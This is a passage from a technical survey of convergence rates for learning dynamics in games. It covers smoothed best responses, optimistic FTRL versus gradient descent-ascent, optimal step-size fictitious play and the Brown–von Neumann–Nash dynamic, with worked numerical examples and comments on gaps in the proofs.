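Chen and colleagues remove the exponential with a small change to the rule. The strategy now moves towards a mixture that puts weight η on the uniform distribution and 1 − η on the softmax choice. Every action then has a probability of at least η/m, however small η is. For fixed steps with a small enough ratio β/α, the expected Nash gap after K rounds is at most

20√m · K(1 − β)^K + 2mα/η + 32m^(3/2) √α/η^(3/2) + 40m³β/(αη²) + 18ηm

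The constants here depend on the game only through m. Bringing every term down to order ε requires η of order ε for the last term, then α of order ε⁵ for the third, and β/α of order ε³ for the fourth. So β is of order ε⁸, and because the first term takes about 1/β rounds to disappear, the total is of order ε^(−8) rounds, up to logarithms.

This bound is polynomial but very large. For two actions and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁷ rounds with the best choice of η, α and β, and halving the target multiplies the number by 256. Chen and colleagues think the bound is unlikely to be the best possible.

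They compare the bound for smoothed best responses with results for mirror descent, a family of rules in which the next strategy does well against the latest payoff estimates without moving far from the current one. For players who see only their own payoffs, the first mirror descent bound was also of order ε^(−8), and later papers improved it to ε^(−5) and then ε^(−4). Under the two later bounds, halving the target ε takes 32 and 16 times as many rounds, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because both the rules and the guarantees differ. The first mirror descent result holds with high probability at all rounds, whereas the bound for smoothed best responses concerns an expected value, with step sizes chosen for one target.

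Faizal and colleagues show that a polynomial bound does not require explicit exploration. The value ℓ is a permanent floor on the action probabilities, but the proof needs a floor only while the players are learning. Each round moves x a fraction β towards a new target, so no probability can shrink by more than a factor of 1 − β per round, and after k rounds every action still has a probability of at least (1 − β)^k/m. The gap falls to ε in a number of rounds of order ln(1/ε)/β, and by then this floor has dropped only to a power of ε.

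Their rule also divides the step for qₐ by the current probability of a, so that all estimates improve at the same average speed. For any ν > 0, it reaches a Nash gap of ε within a multiple of m¹⁰/ε^(8+ν) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, though the multiple grows as ν approaches zero. The exponential constants in the table therefore probably reflect the proof more than the players' behavior.

Chen and colleagues extend their result to zero-sum stochastic games, in which the players' actions also influence which game they face next. Each player estimates the value of every state independently. The two players' estimates need not sum to zero, so the game they are learning at any moment is not exactly zero-sum and the cross terms no longer cancel. The proof adds a Lyapunov function that measures the sum of the two players' value estimates, and combines four drift inequalities instead of two.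 With exploration, the number of rounds is again of order ε^(−8), but the constants depend on the game, in particular on how often play visits the rarest state.

### Current strategies and the need to forget

Many learning rules have good convergence rates for average play but not for the strategies players are currently using. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, which, unlike the ordinary rule, counts the latest payoffs twice, as a guess at the next ones. In zero-sum games, the average strategies of its softmax version have a Nash gap of order 1/T after T rounds, and the current strategies also converge.

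They show that the current strategies can still take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium, even with two actions per player. In their game, the row player pays the column player the amount shown, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the column player mixes almost evenly. Suppose δ = 0.01 and both players use softmax with a learning rate of 0.1, starting from even mixtures. If we approximate the learning rule by a differential equation, the players' strategies then evolve as follows.

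- The column player moves towards column 2, which at first earns far more. This makes row 1 cheaper for the row player, who soon plays it almost always.
- Column 1 is now the better column, but only by 0.01 per round. The column player needs about 2,500 rounds to return to an even mixture, and in that time row 1 builds up a lead of about 700 points over row 2.
- From then on row 2 is cheaper, but the row player keeps choosing row 1 until the lead is gone. Around round 5,000 the column player chooses column 1 with probability 0.92, and the row player could gain about 0.43 by switching.

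With δ = 0.001, this takes about ten times as long. Cai and colleagues prove that for every small enough δ, the gap is still above a fixed constant at some round of order 1/δ or later. The result covers the softmax cost and several other common costs, for any fixed learning rate below a certain limit. So no bound that depends only on the number of actions and rounds can tend to zero. Bounds whose constants depend on the game do exist. In games with a single equilibrium, the softmax version converges exponentially fast, but the constants can be arbitrarily bad.

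Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids this problem. Each player adjusts the current strategy in the direction of the latest payoffs and then moves to the nearest valid mixed strategy. When row 1 already has probability 1, further evidence in its favour doesn't change the strategy, so no lead builds up. The gap of the current strategies is at most a constant divided by √T, where the constant is polynomial in the numbers of actions and the largest payoff.

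In simulations with δ = 0.01, Cai and colleagues found that this rule spirals quickly into the equilibrium, while three versions of the optimistic leader rule keep overshooting it. The probability of row 2 became so small that they had to compute with 1,000 digits. When they decreased the learning rate over time, the cycles became smaller but took more rounds. They leave open whether the smallest gap so far, rather than the current one, shrinks at a rate that holds for all games.

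### Choosing the best step size

Overshooting slows fictitious play in zero-sum games. To reduce it, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* keeps the best responses but replaces the step size 1/(t+1) with the one between a small δ and 1 that minimizes the Nash gap. Both players use the same step size, and finding it requires the whole payoff matrix and both strategies, so the method is more a way to compute an equilibrium than a model of how people learn.

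If the best responses do not change during a step of size λ, the gap shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − λ. In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting at rock, the first four steps are 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the gap after the tth of these is 2/(3t). Each step ends where two actions tie as best responses. If both players then choose the same best response as before, the optimal step is zero, and the method needs the minimum step δ to keep moving.

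The theorem gives a gap of order 1/(κT) after T rounds, down to a floor of order √(δ/κ). The constant κ depends on the game, and the paper does not bound it. It is based on the ratio of a player's advantage from playing the best response instead of the next-best action to the Nash gap. The paper defines κ as the largest value of this ratio over all states, but the proof uses κ as a lower bound on the ratio. The smallest value is zero even in matching pennies, because one player can be almost indifferent while the other still has much to gain. The proof therefore gives a rate only if the ratio stays above some positive number along the method's path.

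The experiments were more encouraging than the theory. In games with random payoffs and n actions per player, the gap fell roughly like n/T for both n = 50 and n = 500. For n = 50, the new method reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play.

The paper also suggests trying the method in potential games, where we can prove a polynomial bound if the step maximises the potential. For two players who share the payoff matrix A, moving a fraction λ of the way towards the best responses r and c changes the potential by

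λG + λ²(r − x)·A(c − y) ≥ λG − 2Rλ²

where G is the Nash gap and R the range of the potential. The choice λ = G/(4R) raises the potential by at least G²/(8R), and the best step does at least as well. The potential can rise by at most R in total, so after T rounds the smallest gap so far is at most R√(8/T).

With R = 1, the gap has been 0.1 or lower at least once by round 800, compared with round 1.3 × 10¹⁰ in the bound for ordinary fictitious play. In the games used to prove the lower bounds, only one player wants to switch at a time, so the best step is always a full switch. The players then reach the equilibrium in 3 steps instead of about 3 million rounds in the game of Brandt and colleagues, and in 10 steps instead of 2.5 million rounds in the six-by-six spiral.

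### Responding only to current payoffs

Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, players shift towards actions that currently earn more than their average payoff, and past payoffs have no direct influence. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, run it in discrete rounds in zero-sum games where players see payoffs with random errors. If eₐ is the excess payoff of action a and h the step size, the update is

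xₐ(new) = xₐ + h([eₐ]₊ − xₐ Σ_b [e_b]₊)

The Lyapunov function Γ is half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs, as in contractive games. Zhang and Stella prove that with steps of order t^(−2/3), the expected value of Γ falls as t^(−2/3) until it reaches a floor set by the errors. Because Γ is quadratic in what players can gain, the Nash gap falls only as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

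As stated, their drift inequality is too weak to give this rate. It contains an error term C₃h², where C₃ is a constant that depends on the game. For steps of order t^(−2/3), this error is of order t^(−4/3), which is larger than the t^(−5/3) decay at Γ ≈ t^(−2/3), so the inequality gives a rate of only t^(−4/9). But without payoff errors, the strategies move by an amount proportional to h√Γ. The error term is then at most a constant multiple of h²Γ, small enough for the stated rate.

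The floor exists because the update ignores negative excess payoffs. At equilibrium, an error that makes an action look better than average moves the strategy towards that action, but an error in the other direction has no matching effect, so the errors don't cancel. If the payoff errors have standard deviation σ and a player has n actions, Zhang and Stella bound the long-run value of Γ by ½(n − 1)√n · σ. For n = 3 and σ = 0.1 this bound is 0.17, at which a player could still gain up to 0.59 by switching.

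Zhang and Stella compare the rule experimentally with methods that add a regularising term to the payoffs and adjust it over time. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 12 on one pairing and 1 on the other two, their rule converges more smoothly, though a competing method sometimes ends with a smaller gap. When the stakes change every 1,250 or 2,500 rounds, their rule recovers faster after each change, and none of the settings they tried for the competing method worked well throughout.
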